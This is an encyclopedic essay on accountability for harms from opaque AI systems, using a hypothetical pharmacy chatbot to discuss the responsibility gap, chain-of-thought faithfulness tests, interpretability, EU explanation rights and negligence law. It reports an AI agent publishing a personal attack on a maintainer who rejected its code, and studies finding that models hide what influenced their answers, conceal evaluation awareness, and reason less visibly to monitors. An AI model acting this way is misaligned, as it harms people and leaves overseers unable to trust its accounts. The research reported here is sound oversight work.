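# Accountability for the outcomes of AI systems whose reasoning users cannot inspect

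## What users cannot see and who can be made to answer

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who has to answer when people act on an AI system's output and it does harm. Similar questions arise about doctors, engineers and civil servants, whose decisions outsiders often cannot follow either. Machine learning, the method behind almost all current AI, makes these questions harder. Programmers of conventional software write the rules it follows. In machine learning, people choose a goal and a set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs come close enough to the goal. This is how developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A chatbot's user sees a fluent answer but not the calculation behind it. The engineers who trained the model can look at every weight and still be unable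 to explain why it gave that answer.

### A pharmacy chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot that answers questions about combining medicines. The chain did not train the underlying language model. It pays a technology firm for access, adds its own instructions and puts the result on its website. Customers ask 200,000 questions a year. One answer in 5,000, or 40 a year, is dangerously wrong, and one in ten of those causes an injury. The four injuries cost 50,000 euros each on average, so the yearly loss is 200,000 euros, or one euro per question.

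The technology firm is the developer, the organisation that builds and trains the AI system. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that offers the system to others or uses it in its own work. (A company that trains a model and also runs the chatbot is both.) The customer who types the question is the user. An affected person is anyone whom an output harms, whether or not they are the user. Suppose a son asks whether his mother can take an anti-inflammatory painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot answers with a confident yes, he gives her the tablets, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. Some of the people injured each year are, like her, relatives who never saw the chatbot, agreed to no terms and read no warning.

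### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when a person affected by its output cannot find out how the system produced it. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or a state may deliberately keep the workings secret. The affected person may lack the technical skill to follow them. The workings may also be too hard for anyone to follow, because of how machine-learning algorithms operate and the scale at which they have to run.

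The mother in the pharmacy case probably faces all of these at once, and they need different remedies. A court or regulator can order a company to disclose what it keeps secret, and an expert witness can supply the missing skill, but these remedies help little when even the developer cannot interpret the model.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explained why such models are hard to inspect. Older "expert systems" stored their knowledge as written rules, which an engineer could read and correct. A neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, has no such rules. Training spreads what the network has learned across its weights, and people can only infer it by feeding in test cases and watching what comes out. Researchers have since made some progress in looking inside, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as partial explanations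 of processes simpler than the models' most advanced abilities. A chatbot will also explain its answer on request, but the explanation may leave out the factors that produced the answer.

Whether a system is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls opacity "shallow" when the affected person cannot learn how a system reached its output but the institution using the system could find out if it wanted to. A bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided" may be an example. When the experts do not know either, Müller calls the opacity standard or "black box" opacity. He reserves "deep" for things that no expert could know, such as what a set of data might reveal once someone combines it with other data or invents a new method of analysis. In his terms, a language model that its own developer does not understand therefore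 has standard opacity, not deep opacity.

One product can have both shallow and standard opacity. If the pharmacy chain told its chatbot to keep answers short and not to send customers to the counter, the mother cannot see that instruction, but the chain can. Neither of them can see how the model then used the instruction.

Müller adds that people who ask "why?" about a decision usually want reasons that justify it, not just a causal explanation. He says the aim is for the humans who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it, and he does not expect the system itself to supply the justification.

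### Accountability and its neighbours

That shift from the machine's workings to people's decisions is already part of the standard definition of accountability. Bovens (2007) set out this definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which was about European Union institutions, and AI researchers have since adopted it. He describes accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

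Bovens wrote that the actor "may" face consequences, so they must be possible but need not follow in every case. If they were impossible, the actor would only be handing out information. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen in many countries, cannot formally punish anyone but still often get redress for people. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, also requires standards for the forum to judge by, which Bovens's definition leaves implicit.

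Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same structure in the Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on their king in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five barons as a forum. Any four of these could take a complaint to the king and demand redress, and if none came, the barons could use force. Kun thinks people affected by AI today are in roughly the same position as the barons before the charter, with weak means of questioning a powerful party or none at all. He also says the process should end in changes to the system, a step most definitions omit, because the purpose of accountability is to protect people from the next harm.

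The pharmacy case helps distinguish accountability from transparency and explanation, which get confused with it. If the chain published its error rate on its website, that would be transparency. Bovens treats such openness only as a prerequisite for accountability, since it does not bring the chain before anyone who can question it. Explanation is one part of accountability, and the actor has to explain its own conduct. The chain can say why it let the chatbot answer questions about blood thinners, what tests it ran before launch and what it did after the first complaint, even if it cannot interpret the model's weights. Opacity makes this account harder to check but does not excuse the chain from giving it.

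Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame or praise. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of a scientist handling a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles and breaks the tube, she has caused her colleagues' deaths, but few would blame her. If she drops it deliberately, she is also morally responsible for them. The duties of her role, such as checking the tubes for cracks, are a third kind of responsibility. A person can deserve blame without any forum ever holding them to account, and a minister may have to answer to parliament for mistakes that were entirely a subordinate's.

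Finally, liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and compensation can be paid without anyone explaining what happened. In the United States, a public fund compensates people for vaccine injuries. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of the fund's awards are settlements, reached without an official ruling on whether the vaccine caused the injury. An injured person may be content with a settlement even though nobody has had to explain anything.

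### The responsibility gap

Matthias's main claim was that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He argued that responsibility ordinarily follows control. If a candle's owner burns the house down with it, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. The operating manual, which is often unwritten, marks the point where control passes from maker to operator.

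A machine that learns upsets this division. Matthias imagined an elevator that adjusts itself to traffic and one day leaves an executive stuck for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The elevator had changed its own settings after installation, so its maker could not have predicted this, and neither could the building's operator. In another of his cases, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) repeats the argument for today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It argues that the agent has no legal personality and that neither its developer nor the user who gave it the task can predict its actions.

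The elevator is an imperfect analogy for the pharmacy chatbot. If the developer fixes the weights before release, the chatbot does not change in use, and the developer and the chain can test the same model that customers will use. They still cannot predict each answer, which is enough to raise Matthias's argument.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues make the most recent version of the claim in *No One to Blame* (2026). Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they listed 20 conditions that can leave nobody accountable. They found 17 of them in OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In one incident, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code submitted by an OpenClaw agent. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify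 the person who had set it running. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability throughout the supply chain.

The paper's title is stronger than its finding. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a continuum. A company can remove some with measures that already exist, such as deciding in advance which person must answer for the system, but most would need new rules or different incentives. They consider only one thing impossible in principle, which is making the AI system itself answer, because it can experience neither punishment nor remorse. Even then, the law can assign liability to humans or restrict the system's use. They also admit that OpenClaw may have scored high because it is the most autonomous agentic system publicly documented.

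A pharmacy chain is much easier to hold accountable than an anonymous operator because it has a name, an address and a contract with its developer. Some of the 20 conditions would remain, especially the division of work among several firms and departments, which Bovens, drawing on public administration, called the "problem of many hands". Courts have a well-tried way around this problem in public administration, which is to hold the organisation itself accountable for the outcome without waiting to find out which employee did what.

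### The choices people made

Lauwaert and Oimann reply to Matthias that control at the moment of harm is not necessary for responsibility. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist has no control of the car at that moment, but the driver knew of the risk, could weigh it and chose to drive. They hold that the same goes for people who put autonomous systems to use, who cannot tell when an accident will happen but know, or ought to know, what kinds are possible.

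Matthias considered a similar argument in a footnote and rejected it. Even if 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he wrote, that is no guarantee against errors, and so it does not settle who is responsible. He seems to reject the argument too quickly, because a chain that has measured its chatbot can expect about 40 dangerous answers a year, even if it cannot predict which customers will get them. It can use that estimate to decide whether to offer the service, for which medicines and with what checks. A chain that never measured its chatbot has little more excuse, since it should have done so. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a maker might be responsible for selling the elevators if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers. That concession applies to many cases, but it does little to help the mother, who had no manual to read.

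Hilbert takes the reply further. People choose what a model is trained to achieve, its data, the setting in which it operates and the questions put to it, so in his view an unbroken chain of human decisions leads to the outcome. He compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, whose maker is answerable for the odds even without choosing the throw. One of his cases shows that an outcome can be traced to a human decision without anyone reading a model's weights. A type of algorithm that affects roughly 200 million people a year in the United States gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients, because its designers had set it to predict past healthcare costs instead of medical need.

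Hilbert's argument is weak because it attaches responsibility to foreseeable categories of harm, and almost any harm becomes foreseeable if the category is wide enough. Lauwaert and Oimann are more careful and accept that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. This hardly matters for the pharmacy, since a wrong answer about combining medicines is the most foreseeable error.

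It is less obvious who should be held accountable. Lauwaert and Oimann regard the user as the most obvious culprit, but the users they discuss are a military commander and the occupant of a self-driving car. The son in the pharmacy case asked because he did not know the answer. Blaming him would come close to what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame despite having had little control. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) applies the term to software development.

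Most people seem to hold developers responsible. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause, and they gave the human user lower ratings when the story included a developer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all of 24 risks. They rated affected people, whom they considered the most vulnerable, as much less responsible. These opinions cannot settle who ought to answer, but they suggest that the responsibility gap is a less natural conclusion than Matthias supposed.

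Hilbert discusses a case much like the pharmacy's, in which a user asks a health chatbot a neutral question and gets dangerous misinformation. He argues that the harm was foreseeable and that choices by both the developer and the deployer led to it, yet no one can trace it to a particular setting in the model. He calls this a failure of evidence, not of the concept of causation. The mother's lawyers could name both companies on the first day, but they would then have to show what the companies should have done differently, and most of the records they would need belong to the companies.

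## Whether an explanation can replace inspection

The mother's lawyers would need those records less if the chatbot could explain its own answers. Suppose the son had asked why the two medicines were safe together, and the chatbot had replied that the painkiller acts on inflammation and the blood thinner on clotting, so they do not interfere with each other. This is wrong, because many anti-inflammatory painkillers also weaken clotting and irritate the stomach, but the son could not have known that. The explanation may also have had nothing to do with how the model produced its original answer. Perhaps the son's hopeful wording made a yes more likely, or the chain's instruction to keep answers short caused the model to leave out a warning.

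A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the output, whether or not the output is correct. If the chatbot had reported the effect of the chain's instruction, the mother's lawyers would have learned far more than from a plausible paragraph about inflammation.

### What counts as faithful

Language models often write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps often improve the answer, and they look like a record of how the model reached it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the central claims relied on the written steps as an account of the model's real reasoning. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

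Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the result. The answer must depend on the steps and not on something else that the steps obscure. The explanation must include every critical cause, though not every calculation. Finally, the logic should hold, but the researchers relax this condition because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

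An AI system can give a correct answer but wrongly explain how it reached it. Researchers who traced the workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it solved 36 + 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and one near 60. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

### The hint test

Researchers can rarely trace a model's workings in that way, so most of them measure faithfulness from outside. They ask the model a question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint planted in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The score is a simple fraction:

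faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that the hint changed

*CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter version that uses only open-ended questions the model answers correctly without the hint, so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

The best-known result comes from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so users cannot treat detail as a sign of honesty.

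Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Across 498 questions, there were 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models did not do consistently better.

These figures do not show that explanations have become more faithful since 2025. Young and Anthropic both tested DeepSeek-R1, and Young's score of 74.8 per cent was almost double Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge counted more statements as acknowledgements, and that the model itself may have changed. When he scored the same answers with a different method, the average for all 12 models rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. A single faithfulness score therefore means little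 unless the developer also publishes how it was obtained.

The reasoning acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but hints from an expert only 53.9 per cent of the time. A customer can unintentionally give the pharmacy's chatbot an expert hint by saying that a friend who is a nurse thinks the combination is fine.

Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they regard any notable amount of it as dangerous. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) object that the tests cover only one known influence and one expected effect. They cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions.

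Another test edits the reasoning itself. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers change a step in a shopping problem so that the total becomes 12 apples instead of 8. If the model carries on with 12, the written steps are driving the answer. If it carries on with 8 as though nothing had happened, the answer is coming from somewhere else. (Sometimes the model notices the change and corrects it.)

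Studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggest that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. On other tasks, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is discouraging for the pharmacy, because a model can probably recall whether two common medicines interact without written reasoning.

### What users get to see

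Most of these measurements concern the full chain of thought, which many users never see. OpenAI has shown users a summary instead of the raw reasoning since it released its first reasoning model in 2024, and Anthropic began summarising Claude's reasoning in 2025. A company like the pharmacy chain, which builds its own product on such a model, may show its customers no reasoning at all.

A model's reasoning can mention the hint much more often than its final answer does. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but the final answer did so in only about 28.6 per cent. The reasoning of OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of cases, and its final answers never did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the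 answer in 55.4 per cent of them, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. A deployer that keeps the full reasoning therefore has better evidence than its customers, even if that evidence is incomplete.

A model's written reasoning may become a less complete record of its thinking. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the newest models do more of their thinking without putting it in their text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

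### Reading the network itself

Interpretability research tries to avoid the problem by studying the network directly. A network consists of many small units called neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued against the view, held by most researchers for years, that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts and is therefore nearly useless as a unit of explanation. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact number depends on what counts as one job.

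Others have since found some support for him. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from Cammarata's own company, Goodfire, presents neurons as predictable units that people can describe concisely. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings: text about who wrote the fourth Gospel and text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in only about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

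Researchers can know what single neurons do and still not know why a model told someone that two medicines were safe together. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His figure and Cammarata's do not necessarily conflict, since one can know what most parts of a machine do but little about how they work together. Size adds to the difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

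Some tools turn a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic used one of them before it released Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down. Karvonen and colleagues, who include some of the tool's inventors, later gave it and two other tools a harder test, in which an AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. Their sentences usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other.

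Interpretability methods can also find explanations where none exist. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

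A more basic obstacle for users is that these methods need the model's weights or internal activity, which the developer of a closed model does not share. Outside experts can use the methods on open models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in such models. Neither the pharmacy chain, which only rents access to its model, nor the son, who has only a text box, can use these methods.

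The chain could still learn something by changing the question. In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. They found an important cause of the error without inspecting the model's weights, and a full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars. The chain could ask its chatbot the son's question repeatedly, with and without the instruction to keep answers short. This would work only if it had kept his exact words and could still run the same version of the model. If the wrong answer came up once in several hundred attempts, 30 attempts would probably not reproduce it.

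### Legal rights to an explanation

European law already gives some people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the customer had failed an automated credit check. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the person how far different data about them would have led to a different result may. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which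 decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A company that passed on a language model's own account of its reasoning could fail to meet it, because such accounts often leave out what changed the answer. The court's suggestion about different data resembles the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, and a company can follow it without understanding how its model works internally. Doing so is much easier for a credit score with a few dozen inputs than for a chatbot that accepts any sentence.

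Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from deployers. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to explain the model's internal workings. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" package delays the rules that define these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, so the right has little to apply to before then.

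Both rights suit people whom an institution has refused something, so neither is likely to help the mother, who was harmed by advice. The chain made no decision about her, since the chatbot only answered her son's question. Annex III also does not list chatbots that give advice about medicines. Such a chatbot might count as a medical device and be high-risk under another part of the Act, but Article 86 does not cover that part.

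### Whether good results are enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that a system may not need to be explainable if its results are well validated. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies mood. London adds that medical theories about causes have often been wrong, so a careful trial protects patients better than a convincing account of the mechanism. He concludes that the first question in medicine should be whether a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use.

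*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case that shows how accuracy can mislead. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same data contained a readable rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided not to use the network because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it.

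London can answer that the test was at fault because it measured how well the models predicted deaths under existing care, not whether it was safe to send patients home. That is fair, but the researchers noticed the problem only because they could read one of the models. The analogy with aspirin is also limited, because aspirin tablets are much alike, while the pharmacy's chatbot writes a new answer to each of the 200,000 questions it receives a year, and a test covers only the questions that someone thought to include.

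London's argument is still strong in the pharmacy case. If the chain's human staff gave dangerous answers more often than once in 5,000 questions, rejecting the chatbot because its answers cannot be explained would injure more people than using it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew the opposite conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect one could replace the model, and that the user cannot tell which cases those are. She also denied that readable models usually have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or number of convictions. A few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial system used by American courts. She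 proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

Rudin's proposal can still apply to the chatbot, even though nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation as well as a large language model, because the chain does not need a language model for the whole job. Pharmacists already use tables of known interactions, which anyone with the right training can read and correct. The language model could identify the medicines in a customer's question, and the chatbot could then use the table to check for interactions. The model might still mistake one medicine for another, but the chatbot could show the customer the names it had identified and ask for confirmation. Rudin's argument is strongest here because a readable system can do the most dangerous part of the task.

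### Whether people are any easier to read

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that it is a double standard to insist on seeing the inner workings of an algorithm but not those of a person. A judge can give reasons for a sentence but cannot report what happened in their brain, and prejudice or tiredness may have influenced them without their knowledge. Society accepts the judge's reasons anyway, so Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give the kind of explanations people give each other.

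Human explanations are often unfaithful, but people do not rely on explanations alone when they trust a pharmacist. A pharmacist has passed examinations and can lose their licence. A pharmacist who gives one customer a reason is also somewhat committed to it, because colleagues can ask why the next customer got different treatment. None of this applies to a chatbot, and a flaw in it can affect every customer who asks a similar question. The comparison with people therefore does little to justify accepting the chatbot's own explanation, though it does support asking the pharmacy chain to give reasons for using the chatbot.

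Wood and Rebera (2026) rely on the user's judgement instead. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and know enough about what the system does. Their main examples are military. If a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, a guard can look at the video and see the mistake. The son had nothing comparable to check, and a customer who could check the answer would have had less reason to ask.

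Courts have long faced a similar problem with expert government agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American law responded by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons, so that judges could review decisions without having the same expertise. Caputo thinks this preserved a form of accountability but had growing drawbacks, as courts increasingly checked procedure instead of substance. One agency recently took three years to change a single number in an air-quality standard and published a 200-page preamble to explain the change.

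Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their systems. A similar file at the pharmacy chain could show which version of the chatbot answered the son and whether anyone had tested it on questions about blood thinners. He could not have learned either fact by asking the chatbot to explain itself.

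## What careful development requires

Even with a complete file, the mother's lawyers would have to show that the chain failed to take due care, which in negligence law means the precautions a reasonable organisation would take against foreseeable harm. A company can be judged on how carefully it tests a model, decides to release it and responds to complaints, but it does not have to prevent every injury or understand everything about its product.

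### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of a reasonable precaution in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

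B < P × L

Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the burden has to be less than the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's software can hold back about 4,000 answers a year that involve high-risk medicines, so that a pharmacist can check each one before the customer sees it. At 30 euros each, the review costs 120,000 euros a year. The pharmacist catches 30 of the 40 dangerous answers. One dangerous answer in ten causes an injury costing 50,000 euros, so each catch saves 5,000 euros on average and the review saves 150,000 euros. Under the formula, the chain has a duty to carry it out. With a more reliable chatbot, the same review might not be worth its cost:

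| Rate of dangerous answers | Dangerous answers a year | Caught by the pharmacist | Expected loss prevented | Cost of review | Duty to review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 40 | 30 | €150,000 | €120,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 6,250 | 32 | 24 | €120,000 | €120,000 | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 15 | €75,000 | €120,000 | No |

The chain's duty therefore depends on a failure rate that it can learn only by testing. Testing is also a precaution, so the same formula applies to it. Suppose the chain thinks that rates of one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 are equally likely. The review would then save 112,500 euros on average, which is less than it costs, so the chain would skip it. Half the time, a reliable test would show that skipping the review was a mistake, and correcting it would gain the chain 30,000 euros. The test is therefore worth up to 15,000 euros a year. It is worth far more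 if the chain cannot rule out a much higher rate. At one dangerous answer in 500, the chatbot would injure 40 people a year and cause losses of 2 million euros.

A chain with the more reliable chatbot would still have to consider cheaper precautions. If better software could halve the number of answers held back without missing any additional dangerous ones, the review would cost 60,000 euros and save 75,000, so the chain would have a duty to carry it out.

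In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that the burden of checking an AI system's output is hard to define when the system is opaque. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot check the result by looking at the same scan. The burden is then practically infinite, and the hospital might owe nothing.

Explaining the model may be impossible, but other precautions are not. The hospital could compare the system's findings with later biopsies, and a pharmacist can check an answer about two common medicines without knowing how the model produced it. The formula uses the cost of preventing the harm, which may be much lower than the cost of explaining the model.

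Htin's doubts about human reviewers are more troubling for the pharmacy. In a 2016 experiment, a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit, although it had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. At most one in 100 of the answers the pharmacist reviews would be dangerous, so her attention could easily drift. If she caught only 20 of the 40 dangerous answers, the review would save 100,000 euros and no longer be worth its cost. Htin suggests making reviewers do some of the work before they see the machine's output. The pharmacist could write down her own answer first, but this would take longer and raise the cost.

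The result also depends on whose losses count. Without any review, a change to the model that halved the failure rate would save this chain 100,000 euros a year. If the change cost a million euros, the chain could reasonably refuse to pay for it. But if 20 similar chains used the same model, the change would save 2 million euros in its first year, and the developer would have a duty to make it. Htin makes a related point with the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

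### Foreseeable harm

Courts usually take the same view of foreseeability as Matthias's critics. They require only that a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact injury. For example, a restaurant that leaves fish in the sun should know that someone may fall ill, even though it cannot know which customer.

However, the kind of harm must not be as broad as Hilbert's argument allows. One way to limit it is to require a category narrow enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "the chatbot may approve a dangerous combination with a blood thinner" suggests tests and a pharmacist's review, while "AI may harm someone" is too broad to suggest any particular precaution.

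In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that developers are in a much better position than users to foresee an AI system's errors. People predict each other's behaviour from shared experience, and they wrongly apply the same expectations to a machine that sounds human. Developers could discover many of its errors with enough time and money, but have little incentive to look. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and intervened. Rane says the jury was unconvinced, although it assigned about two-thirds of the blame to the driver. The son has a better case than that driver because he had nothing comparable to monitor.

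If a company were liable only for risks it knew about, it could protect itself by not testing. Courts therefore also consider what it should have known. Rane goes further, proposing that courts presume AI is unsuitable for uses where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut the presumption by publishing a full account of how its model behaves, or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of real uses. This would reward companies for looking for errors, though a small pharmacy chain might struggle to afford the evidence.

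### Industry custom

A developer may not escape liability by showing that it did what every other developer does. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugboats that lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the decision rested on comparing the cost of a radio with the cost of the lost cargo, the same kind of comparison as the Hand formula.

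Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States because courts can use them as evidence of what is reasonable. A company that ignores a well-known standard may therefore have to explain why, though following the standard does not guarantee that it will win in court.

Leading developers do share some customs. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. These policies would be of limited use to a court considering the mother's injury because they address much larger dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than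 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. Four injuries a year at one pharmacy chain are far below that level, and so are four at each of a hundred chains, since no single incident links them.

### Before release

Several current texts describe the steps a careful organisation should take. NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 with four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, but the digital omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to a chatbot that counted as a medical device. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the most powerful models.

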